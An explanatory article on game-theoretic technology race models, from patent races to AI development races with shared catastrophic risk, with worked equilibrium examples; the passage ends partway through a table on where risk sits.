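# Technology race models with shared risk and the timing of deployment

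## What a technology race model contains

A technology race model is a mathematical game in which several actors compete to obtain a technology first, such as companies after a patent, states after a weapon, or laboratories after a more capable AI system. It is a race because coming first is worth much more than coming second. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives "large gains from relative advantage" as the defining feature. In the oldest models, which economists built to study patents, the losers lose only what they spent on research. Newer models add a disaster that any one racer can cause and that harms all of them. Researchers use these models to study when a racer would deploy a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

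The patent literature starts with Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and two similar models that other economists published a year later. Before that, theorists had mostly studied one firm planning its research against "rivals" whose behaviour the theorist fixed in advance. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, suggests that this hardly counts as competition, which needs at least two players who are each trying to do their best.

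Decades later, Dafoe's agenda included a request for similar models of AI to help answer questions such as whether a race gets more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He pointed to a formal model of AI race risk, *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in a journal in 2016. Political scientists followed with models of states racing for dangerous weapons, and by 2026 economists had returned to the subject. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose research could end their industry. Drew Fudenberg had co-written one of the early patent race papers in 1983.

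### The parts

Most models have two players, because these are easier to solve. The players are often identical except in one respect. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), for example, has two firms that differ only in how much they know at the start, which makes one the leader and the other the laggard.

The actions vary much more. Loury's firms each choose a level of research effort once, at the start, and cannot change it. Doraszelski's firms keep adjusting their effort as both learn. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each AI laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm decides only when to stop, and it cannot start again.

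Information is what each player knows when it acts. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares three cases: no state knows anyone's capability, including its own; each state knows only its own; or every state knows everyone's. There may also be a detection lag, a delay before a racer learns that its rival has stopped. Uncertainty about the research itself is separate, since even an inventor with no rivals does not know when the experiment will work.

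The prize is how much more the winner earns than a loser. If a patent gives perfect protection, the loser gets nothing and the race is winner-takes-all. If the loser can imitate the invention and earn something from it, the prize is smaller and competitors have less reason to hurry.

The model also needs a rule that ends the race. A patent race ends with the first discovery. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms go on until both have stopped or disaster strikes, and firms that stop in time keep earning from what they have already built. The interesting question is therefore how far the firms go, rather than who gets there first, as in a patent race.

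### Hazard rates and discounting

The timing of discoveries and disasters is uncertain, so the models describe both with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard *h*, the probability that the event happens by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*). Gan gives the example of a disaster hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year the hazard adds up to 0.12, and the probability of disaster is about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because the disaster can only happen once. When the hazard changes over time, the modeller adds it up month by month into a total *H*, and the probability is 1 − e^(−*H*).

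The hazards of independent racers add. If one firm has a 2 percent monthly hazard of making the discovery and its rival has 1 percent, the combined hazard is 3 percent a month. The discovery then takes 33 months on average, and the first firm has a two-in-three chance of making it first. A constant hazard is also "memoryless", which means that a firm that has worked on the problem for ten years is no more likely to solve it next month than a firm that started yesterday and works equally hard. This assumption simplifies the algebra but is a rather odd description of research, and Doraszelski wrote his model largely to remove it.

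A race model also discounts prizes that arrive later. With a discount rate *r*, a prize *V* that arrives at time *t* is worth *V*e^(−*rt*) today. Gan uses 0.25 percent a month, so a dollar due in 18 months is worth about 96 cents. Add a disaster hazard of 1 percent a month and the same dollar is worth about 80 cents, because it may never come. The hazard therefore adds to the discount rate, but it depends on the racers' own choices, whereas the discount rate is a given.

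### Equilibrium, with two firms

Suppose firms A and B race for a prize worth 100, and each can work carefully or fast. Two careful firms have even chances, and so do two fast ones, but a fast firm beats a careful one nine times in ten. Each firm that goes fast also brings its own 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. The numbers are only an illustration. Expected winnings are as follows, with A's first:

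| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A fast** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

If only one side goes fast, its expected payoff is 72, which is a 90 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, multiplied by the 80 percent chance that there is no disaster. If both go fast, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, so they split an expected prize of 64.

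A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has exactly one. A does better by going fast whether B is careful (72 against 50) or fast (32 against 8). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 32 each, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both were careful. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which John Nash shared, Mäler gave trade wars and pollution as real examples of this kind of collective irrationality.

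A higher risk of disaster can change the equilibria in that table. If each fast firm's chance of disaster rises to 50 percent, going fast against a careful rival yields 45, less than the 50 from being careful. Against a fast rival, going fast yields 12.5, still more than the 5 from being careful. "Both careful" and "both fast" are now both equilibria, and each firm wants to do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, "both careful" becomes an equilibrium at a risk of about 44 percent per fast firm, and above 80 percent a firm should be careful no matter what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same order of cases in a much richer game, where two firms choose between racing (full speed) and pacing (no faster than safety advances). At low disaster risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and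 at high risk only pacing is.

The table has no before and after, and a race does, so the models need stricter versions of Nash's idea.

A **subgame-perfect equilibrium** requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. This rules out empty threats. Suppose A threatens to race recklessly unless B quits. If carrying out the threat after B stays in would only hurt A, B can ignore it.

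A **Markov-perfect equilibrium** is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the current state, such as how much each firm knows, and not on how that state came about. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, describe this as letting bygones be bygones. This restriction makes models far easier to solve, but it rules out deals such as "I stay careful as long as you always have been", unless the state includes past conduct.

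A **perfect Bayesian equilibrium** applies to races in which players have private information. Each player assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, updates them based on what its rivals do, and acts as well as it can given those beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it because a state may know its own capability but have to guess its rival's.

### Private risk and shared disaster

A private risk falls only on the racer who causes it. The experimental game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is nearly a pure case. Each round, a company takes either a safe step, which costs money and moves it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5 and raises its chance of a setback. The setback can happen only to a company that is in front, and it does not destroy what the other company has.

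A shared disaster harms everybody. If the first table's 20 percent risk were private instead, a fast firm that had an accident would drop out and its rival would take the prize. A fast firm facing a careful one would still expect 72, but the careful firm would expect 28 instead of 8, so in this case the extra harm from a shared disaster falls entirely on the careful firm. When both go fast, each expects 48 under private risk, and together they lose 4 points to accidents, compared with 36 under shared disaster. Both firms going fast is the only equilibrium in either version.

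A racer takes more shared risk than the group would choose because it ignores its rival's losses from a disaster and counts what it takes from the rival as a gain. If both firms are careful, each has an expected payoff of 50. If A goes fast instead, the 20 percent chance of disaster lowers each firm's expected payoff by 10, but A considers only its own loss. A's better odds of winning also shift 32 from B to A, which is a gain for A but only a transfer for the pair. On net, A gains 22 and B loses 42, a combined loss of 20.

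The first problem gets worse with more racers. If *N* equal laboratories would all lose the same stake in a disaster, each one weighs only one *N*th of the combined loss it risks. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Even a perfect agreement among the laboratories would cover only their own stakes. A disaster can also hurt people outside the race, who do not appear in the payoffs.

### Three choices about timing

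Deployment means putting the technology to use. A racer can deploy a technology it does not fully understand in order to take the prize before a rival can. In doing so, it accepts whatever danger is left in the design.

A racer may also go ahead for a different reason: it expects its rival to deploy soon and carelessly, and hopes that ending the race will remove the rival's reason to try. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) builds this motive into a model of a race between states. The word "pre-emption" covers both decisions, which is confusing because a racer with the second motive thinks it is making the world safer. Whether it is right depends on its guess about the rival. Suppose its own early attempt carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, the rival's would carry 20 percent, and waiting would let it deploy safely if the rival held off. Going early then lowers the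 total risk only if the rival is more than 25 percent likely to go ahead.

A developer can also wait to deploy until the risk is better understood. The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping an irreversible decision open while more information comes in, and it exists only if someone is learning. In Gan's calibrated model, slowing down without learning more about safety only prolongs the danger.

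Papers on technology races often use the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, to illustrate these elements. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, a disaster everyone would have shared. Teller privately urged the government to delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests, which illustrates the case for waiting. The team found ignition improbable, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until the Trinity test in July 1945. The fear that Germany would get the bomb first was a reason not to delay, and it illustrates the case for deploying early to win.

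The other motive for haste is the belief that a rival would be less careful. If the Americans had believed that German physicists were about to run the same test with fewer checks, they would have had a reason to go first even if they cared only about protecting the atmosphere.

The example does not fit perfectly. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity, so the fear of a German bomb can explain the speed of the project better than it explains the final decision to test. Germany was also much further behind than the Americans had supposed. In 1947, *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

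## The patent race and what it assumes about winning

The oldest race models have *n* identical firms racing to make the same invention. The winner collects profits worth *V* on the day of discovery, and the others get nothing. Each firm chooses a yearly hazard rate *h* and pays more for a higher one. If *H* is the combined hazard of all the firms, a firm's chance of winning is its share, *h*/*H*. This ratio is a simple contest success function, a formula that turns the racers' efforts into chances of winning.

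If the firm discounts at rate *r*, adding up its discounted chances of winning at every moment gives an expected prize of *hV*/(*r* + *H*). A rival's effort therefore lowers the firm's expected prize in the same way as a higher discount rate.

The early papers disagree about how a firm pays for its effort. In Loury's model it pays a lump sum *c*(*h*) at the start, as if it were building a laboratory, so its payoff is

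*hV*/(*r* + *H*) − *c*(*h*).

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published much the same model in 1980, with one simplification: each firm ignores its own effect on *H*, as a small shop ignores its effect on the market price. In the same year Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, let the firm pay *c*(*h*) every year until somebody wins, as it would pay salaries. The payoff becomes

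(*hV* − *c*(*h*))/(*r* + *H*).

This reverses one of Loury's main results, that each firm works less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde found that it works more.

### One equilibrium worked by hand

Take the running-cost version with a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a cost of *h*² per year. A firm facing rivals with a fixed combined hazard maximises (*h* − *h*²)/(*r* + *H*), where *H* includes its own *h*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

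(1 − 2*h*)(*r* + *H*) = *h* − *h*².

Dividing both sides by *r* + *H* makes the right-hand side the firm's own expected payoff, *W*, and the condition becomes 2*h* = 1 − *W*. The firm raises its effort until the marginal cost of effort equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race, which it gives up when it wins.

For a lone firm, *H* equals *h*, and the condition reduces to *h*² + 0.2*h* − 0.1 = 0. The positive solution is *h* = 0.232, so the discovery takes 4.3 years on average and the firm's expected profit is 0.537.

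With two rival firms, both choose the same *h* in the symmetric equilibrium, so *H* = 2*h* and the condition becomes 3*h*² − 0.8*h* − 0.1 = 0. The positive solution is *h* = 0.359. The discovery then takes 1.4 years on average, and each firm expects a profit of 0.281.

If the two firms instead chose *h* to maximise their joint profit, they would maximise (2*h* − 2*h*²)/(0.1 + 2*h*). The maximum satisfies *h*² + 0.1*h* − 0.05 = 0, so each firm would choose *h* = 0.179. The discovery would take 2.8 years, and each firm's expected profit would be 0.321. When the firms race, each works twice as hard as this, and their joint profit is about an eighth lower.

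The excess arises because each firm ignores the effect of its choice on its rival's profit. Suppose both firms have a hazard of 0.179 and one raises its own by 0.01. Its expected profit rises by about 0.007, and its rival's falls by about the same amount because the rival is now more likely to lose. Both firms have an incentive to keep raising their hazards until they reach 0.359. At that point the two firms together earn 0.562, hardly more than the 0.537 that one firm would earn alone.

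"Excess" here is measured against the firms' own profits. An invention may be worth much more to society than to its owner, for example because buyers also gain from it, and then a faster race could be good. In this example, the racing speed of 0.359 would be best for society if the invention were worth about 3.3 times as much to society as to the winner.

### Why the way of paying matters

The condition 2*h* = 1 − *W* also explains Lee and Wilde's result. An extra rival lowers *W*, the value of being in the race. This widens the gap between winning and staying in the race, so the firm works harder to win. The rival also shortens the race, which saves the firm some of its running costs.

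A lump sum offers no such saving. The firm has paid in full at the start, and an extra rival only makes the payment less likely to earn anything. Solving both versions with the same numbers gives these efforts per firm:

| Number of firms | Lump-sum cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.409 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.433 |

The direction of change in the two columns matters, but their levels are not comparable because a firm pays *h*² once in one version and every year in the other. With lump-sum costs, effort rises when a second firm enters and falls with each firm after that. A lone firm gives up only a little interest by being slow, so its first rival gives it a much better reason to hurry. Further rivals mostly reduce its chances of winning. In both versions the combined hazard still rises with every firm, so the discovery comes sooner.

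Vickers warns against making too much of the reversal, because one paper compares total spending and the other compares the rate of spending. In the worked example, having a rival raises a firm's rate of spending but lowers its expected total. A lone firm spends 0.054 a year, while each of two rivals spends 0.129. But the race between two is so much shorter that each rival's expected total is 0.180, against 0.232 for the lone firm.

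Real research has both kinds of cost, since a company builds the laboratory first and then pays the staff until someone wins. When Vickers put both into one model, an extra rival could raise or lower each firm's effort. The claim that competition makes each developer work harder therefore depends on an assumption about costs. It is safer to say that competition leads to earlier discovery. Loury's warning that a fixed number of firms will overspend still holds when the model uses running costs instead.

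These models also assume that the firms' luck is independent. If they are all trying the same approach, they tend to succeed or fail together, and a small advantage in effort matters more. Vickers represents this by setting a firm's chance of winning to *h*^*ρ* divided by the sum of all the firms' *h*^*ρ*, where *h* is a firm's effort and *ρ* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A firm that works 10 percent harder than its only rival wins 52 percent of the time at *ρ* = 1 and 72 percent at *ρ* = 10. With two firms, lump-sum costs of *h*² and no discounting, raising *ρ* from 1 to 1.5 raises each firm's effort from 0.354 to 0.433. Discounting complicates the result because firms that duplicate each other's work also take longer to find anything, which makes the prize worth less today.

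### A race in which nobody can be ahead

In the models so far, each firm chooses its effort once. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their effort over time and respond to how much each had learned. In her equilibrium, they ignore what anyone has learned and work harder as time passes. Vickers traced the rising effort to the game's fixed final date and to the discounting of research costs but not the prize, which makes the prize increasingly attractive relative to the cost of pursuing it. When he discounted the prize as well and moved the final date to infinity, the equilibrium became the same constant effort that Lee and Wilde had found with a much simpler model.

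A constant hazard is memoryless, so if nobody has made the discovery by next year, the firms face exactly the game they face today. Vickers concludes that models with a constant hazard are not really models of races, because the runners' positions matter in a race.

Because of this, the worked example describes only how rivalry raises effort between equal firms. It can't describe a race in which one firm leads, falls behind or gives up.

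### When past work counts

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) assumes the opposite, that a firm's hazard depends only on its experience. Both firms work at the same fixed intensity, so the one that starts first always has more experience. Research loses money at first and pays off later. The paper also assumes that the invention is worth pursuing for one firm, but not for two if both stay in until the end.

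In this model a head start of a single day is enough to win the race. Suppose both firms keep going. Eventually the leader has enough experience to break even whatever its rival does, and from then on it will certainly stay. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Anything it spent before then would probably be wasted, so it does better to quit now.

This is called "ε-preemption", where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead and pre-emption means securing the prize before a rival can. The follower leaves because it can never become the favourite. This is striking because discovery is still a matter of luck, and a follower that stayed in might win almost as often as the leader.

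The result no longer holds if the follower can leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in useful knowledge. The paper gives two ways this can happen.

A patent race model can divide the research into stages. Suppose the firms need a preliminary breakthrough before they can work on the final design. The leader is more likely to make it first, but if the follower gets there first by luck, the follower becomes the favourite and the old leader may have to drop out. Depending on the model's parameters, a follower may quit at once, stay until a certain date, or keep going unless the leader makes the breakthrough early enough. The follower's prospects can worsen over time even if the leader has found nothing, because only an early breakthrough by the follower drives the leader out. After enough years, the leader has so much experience that it would stay in the race.

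The other way is to hide progress. In the paper's last model, each firm can move zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A detection lag of one period means that neither firm sees the other's current move before making its own. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

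Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 0.5, two steps cost 2, and the leader has one step to go while the follower has two. If the leader were sure to take one step, the follower would take two to force a tie, expecting 5 for a cost of 2. If the leader were sure to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the second step. So both randomize. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time, and the follower quits 70 percent of the time and takes two steps the other 30 percent. The follower's expected profit is zero.

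A follower that is two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to the cheaper pace. Firms that are level both run at full speed as long as the finish is close enough for the prize to cover the cost. With a shorter detection lag, a follower must be closer to the leader to keep competing. As the lag approaches zero, the model returns to pre-emption, where even a tiny lead makes the follower quit. Better monitoring therefore reduces competition in this kind of race, because a follower has less chance to catch up before the leader notices.

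Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar conclusion in a model without chance. Two players take turns to pay for progress towards a finishing line. Suppose neither would pay to cover more than 10 metres in one move, because that would cost more than the prize is worth. If A is 8 metres from the line and B is 12, B has no reason to move, because it would not pay to finish on its turn and A will finish on the next one. If both are within 10 metres, whoever moves next wins at once. The same reasoning works backwards from the line, so at almost any distance one player is sure to win and the other has no reason to try.

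The safe player then proceeds exactly as if it were alone. Its rival can affect it only at the start of the race, when the safe player may have to make one large move to secure its position. A player that values the prize more, is more patient, or makes progress at lower cost can be safe even if it is further from the finish line than its rival.

### Discouragement by degrees

Putting luck back into a step-by-step race softens the result. In a three-stage race that Vickers solved numerically, a firm's effort depends on how many stages it and its rival still have to complete. The prize is 1, effort *h* costs ½*h*² per unit of time, and there is no discounting:

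| | Rival has 1 stage left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm has 1 stage left** | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| **Firm has 2 left** | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| **Firm has 3 left** | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

When two firms each have one stage left, each exerts an effort of 0.667. If one of them has two stages left, its effort drops to 0.250 and the leader's to 0.378. The leader then has a 60 percent chance of finishing before the follower catches up, and an even chance of winning if the follower does catch up, so its overall chance of winning is 80 percent. If the leader has one stage left and the follower has three, the leader's chance of winning is about 94 percent, even though it works only a quarter as hard as it would against a level rival.

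A firm's effort can depend more on how close its rival is than on how close the firm is to finishing. A firm with two stages left works harder against a rival with three left (0.308) than it would with one stage left against the same rival (0.170).

Other models show the same pattern. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. An earlier version in Vickers's thesis is a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. A firm that leads by one stage is twice as likely as its rival to complete the next, a lead of two makes it four times as likely, and a lead of three makes it eight times as likely. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise finds that the leader in a two-stage race does more research, and that both firms speed up if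 the follower catches up.

These laggards slow down, whereas those in Fudenberg and colleagues' model drop out. Much of the difference comes from the cost of staying in. When effort *h* costs ½*h*², a very small effort costs almost nothing, so even a firm with poor prospects keeps trying a little. If it must pay for a whole research team or none, poor prospects can make it quit. The safer conclusion is that firms compete less intensely when one has a clear lead, and most intensely when they are level and near the end. Even that assumes the laggard cannot switch to riskier research that would give it a better chance of jumping ahead.

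### Five assumptions about winning

The results above also depend on how these models define winning. They assume that there is one prize and a clear finish line, that losers lose only what they spent, that success harms nobody, and that the race ends at discovery.

Because there is only one prize, any chance of winning that one firm gains comes from the others, and this transfer causes the overspending in the worked example. The single prize also makes a lost race final. Vickers studied a series of patents and found that the outcome depended on how the firms competed for customers between races. Fierce price competition tended to let one firm win repeatedly. A leader that wins the next patent widens its cost advantage and can keep a bigger margin, while a laggard that wins may have only slightly lower costs than the old leader, which limits its margin. With milder competition, firms could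 take turns in the lead.

The proofs that a laggard will quit rely on the firms reasoning backwards from a clear finish line. Harris and Vickers also considered players who know the gap between them but not how far they still have to go. They showed that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, but couldn't work out what it looks like. A laggard that doesn't know where the finish line is may not know that it is beaten. The memoryless models have no distances, but they still need a discovery that everyone recognises, because that is how the losers know to stop.

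The assumption that losers lose only their spending fixes the size of the prize, and changing it greatly affects how much effort firms make. In the two-firm example, if the winner still earns 1 but the loser can copy the invention and earn 0.5, the prize halves and each firm's effort falls from 0.359 to 0.239, close to that of a firm with no rival. If losing instead costs a firm 0.5 on top of its research, effort rises to 0.5 and expected profits fall to exactly zero, so the firms are racing only to avoid defeat. What losers actually receive has to be established from evidence, and it may differ between racers. Vickers gives the case of a monopolist that races mainly to keep a newcomer out of the market. The monopolist doesn't need the new patent itself, as long as the newcomer never gets it, and this can make it the stronger competitor even if it is behind.

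Because patent race models assume that success is safe, a race can do harm only by wasting research money. This is why a faster race may be good for society even when it is bad for the firms. A firm considering extra effort therefore weighs only the cost of that effort and its chance of winning. If a discovery could cause a disaster that struck everyone, speed would also carry a risk to society that the winner's profits do not reflect.

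The models treat discovery and deployment as the same event, so the race ends at discovery. The winner collects *V* at once and everyone else stops spending. No firm has to decide whether to test a finished invention for another year, or guess whether a rival with a finished invention would wait. Modeling those choices requires a timing game in which the players are uncertain about what they have made.

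## A patent race with a disaster that strikes everyone

Adding one term to the two-firm race with running costs turns it into a race with a shared disaster. The first firm to succeed still collects the prize *V*, but its success now also imposes an expected loss *K* on each firm. If *V* is 1, a *K* of 0.5 could stand for a 5 percent chance of a disaster that costs each firm ten times the prize. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published paper.

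A firm with hazard *h*, in a race with combined hazard *H*, now has the payoff

(*hV* − *HK* − *h*²)/(*r* + *H*).

The prize comes only with the firm's own success, at rate *h*, but the loss comes with anybody's success, at rate *H*. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2*h* = *V* − *K* − *W*, where *W* is again the firm's own expected payoff. If both firms choose the same *h*, this becomes

3*h*² − (*V* − 2*r*)*h* − (*V* − *K*)*r* = 0.

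With *K* = 0, *V* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the equation is the same as in the riskless race, and *h* is 0.359. With *K* = 0.5, the winner's gain of 1 equals the two firms' combined loss, so success is worth nothing to them jointly. If they could make a binding agreement, they would do no research. Without one, each chooses *h* = 0.319, 89 percent of the riskless figure, and expects to lose 0.138. Neither can do better by changing its rate alone. If its rival stays at 0.319, a firm that slows to 0.25 expects to lose 0.145, and one that speeds up to 0.40 expects to lose 0.146.

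### Why the loss deters so little

If one of these firms quits, its rival keeps working and succeeds after about three years on average, and the quitter still suffers the loss. Discounted to today, that expected loss is 0.381. If the firm stays in the race, the expected loss rises to 0.432 because the first success comes sooner on average. Staying therefore adds only 0.052 to the expected loss. It also costs 0.138 in research but brings an expected prize of 0.432, so the firm is 0.243 better off than if it had quit.

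A firm that succeeds today brings forward a loss that was coming anyway. In general, if the discount rate is *r* and the rival's hazard is *g*, only the fraction *r*/(*r* + *g*) of *K* is due to the firm's own success. At a discount rate of 10 percent and a rival hazard of 0.319, this is 24 percent. The faster the rival works, the smaller this fraction is and the less the disaster affects the firm's decision. Tan (2026) goes further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the shared loss cancels out entirely.

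### Racing, abstaining, or either

If a firm's rival does no research, the disaster can happen only if the firm itself succeeds. The firm therefore weighs the whole of *K* against the prize and does research only if *K* is smaller. This makes "neither firm does research" an equilibrium once *K* reaches 1, the value of the prize. Racing is still an equilibrium as long as the quadratic has a positive solution, which it does up to *K* = *V* + (*V* − 2*r*)²/(12*r*), or about 1.53.

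| Loss *K* to each firm | Racing effort *h* | Each firm's payoff from racing | Is abstaining also an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359 | 0.281 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.319 | −0.138 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.295 | −0.340 | No |
| 1.25 | 0.231 | −0.711 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | −0.833 | Yes |
| 1.6 | none | none | Yes, the only one |

So the firms race if *K* is below 1 and abstain if it is above 1.53. In between, they may do either, depending on how much effort each expects from its rival. At *K* = 1.25, the tipping point is a rival hazard rate of 0.036, or an average of one success every 28 years. If a firm expects a lower rate than this, it works even less than it expects its rival to, and both firms' effort falls to zero. If it expects a higher rate, it works harder than its rival, and both rates rise to 0.231.

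Patience makes the racing equilibrium harder to get rid of, because a patient firm gains little by postponing a disaster that it regards as inevitable. The upper limit rises from 1.53 to 2.35 at a discount rate of 5 percent and to about 9 at 1 percent, so two very patient firms could race towards a loss about nine times as large as the prize. The lower limit stays at 1, so patience doesn't force the firms to race when *K* is above 1, but it lets a race that has already started continue despite a much larger potential loss.

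### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

At a 20 percent risk, the earlier game between careful and fast firms was a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm did better by going fast whatever its rival did, but both ended up worse off than if both had been careful. At 50 percent it was a coordination game, since each firm wanted to match the other. The coordination game usually used in arguments about AI is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner hunts a rabbit instead.

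The race in the worked example is a prisoner's dilemma when *K* is between one third and 1. In that range, each firm does better with some research than with none, whatever its rival does, yet both expect to lose by racing. Below one third, the race is profitable for both firms, though a slower race would be more profitable. Between 1 and 1.53 it is a coordination game, and above 1.53 the firms' interests don't conflict. Whether a risky race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the size of the loss compared with the prize, as well as on the structure of the race.

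Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the game, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, so neither can prevent it by abstaining, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first country to develop AGI receives *A* and the other *B*. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, below one half, and both countries lose *c* if either accelerates.

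Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and a coordination game if it is smaller. If *A* is 110, *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.1, the gain is 40, so the game becomes a coordination game once *c* passes 40.

Even then, the countries may not hold back. A country should choose the baseline pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 40/*c*, which is 80 percent at *c* = 50 and 50 percent at *c* = 80. Both countries also have to recognize the danger. If one of them puts *c* at 20, it accelerates whatever its rival does, and the other does best to accelerate too, even if its own estimate of *c* is much higher.

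Repeating the game helps more. In the RAND report's repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and if one country accelerates, its rival responds by accelerating permanently. If countries earn the same at either pace until AGI arrives, the report's formula implies that restraint can hold whenever *c* exceeds (1 − *p*) times the one-shot gain. At *p* = 0.9 the threshold falls from 40 to 4, because a country that cheats has only one round to profit before its rival catches up. This depends on the rival noticing within a round. Restraint is also harder to sustain if accelerating earns more before AGI arrives, which seems likely for companies that sell each new model.

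Many writers on AI still start from the prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot version between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, identify the dilemma as a central premise of the case for racing and dispute it, partly because they think racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

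The bluntest objection comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay by a philosophy teacher. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that no deterrence is possible unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, each of two sides can build a superintelligent AI or refrain. Winning is worth *W* and losing is worth −*W*, but with probability *q* the winner loses control of its AI and both sides get −*D* instead. If *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), building alone is worse than nobody building, which makes the game a stag hunt. That threshold is 50 percent only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

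The algebra is correct, but the title is overstated, because the essay's game is a prisoner's dilemma below those thresholds. For example, a leader faces one if they put the risk at 2 percent and think doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. A reader also pointed out that someone who expects a successful AI to save them from ageing and death might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

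The essay is right that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose. But the worse losing is, the more trust a pause requires. With *q* at 20 percent and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a side should refrain if it is more than 44 percent sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it has to be 71 percent sure. Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret is therefore serious even in a stag hunt, and the essay itself calls verification and assurance the hard part.

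In both of these models, restraint is never the only equilibrium, except in the essay when doom is certain. This is because once one side has gone ahead, the other can join it without making a disaster more likely. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows how much depends on this assumption, using a game about whether to let AI systems improve themselves. Its cases can be reproduced by assuming that each player that goes ahead gains 1 and causes both players to lose *r*. At *r* = 3/4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at *r* = 3/2 going ahead is a mistake whatever the other player does. If the second player adds no risk to the first's, *r* = 3/2 gives a stag hunt instead. In the worked race, a second firm adds a little danger by bringing the disaster forward, which is enough to stop the racing when *K* is large, as high risk does in Fudenberg and Koh's racing-and-pacing game.

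### Where the risk sits

In the worked example, the risk of disaster arises when a firm succeeds. As long as either firm does any research, one of them eventually succeeds, so halving both firms' effort delays the disaster without making it less likely. A model can instead attach the risk to each step of progress, or to each month in which a dangerous capability exists.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call these "transition risk" and "state risk". Their paper is about the growth of a whole economy, without a race, but it shows how the speed of progress affects total risk. Suppose the hazard at a given level of technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Crossing a given range of technology takes time proportional to 1/speed, so the total hazard over that range is proportional to speed^(*ζ*−1).

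If *ζ* is 1, each step carries a fixed risk. Ten steps with a hazard of 0.01 each give a 9.5 percent chance of disaster, whether they take one year or ten. If *ζ* is 2, perhaps because hurried experiments get fewer checks, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard and raises the chance of disaster to 18 percent. State risk is the case where *ζ* is 0, so only time matters. If a capability carries a 1 percent monthly hazard until a later technology makes it safe, reaching that technology in two years instead of one raises the chance of disaster from 11 to 21 percent.

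| Where the risk sits | Effect of halving the speed | Effect of stopping for good |
|---|---|---|
| At success | Same total risk, later | No risk |
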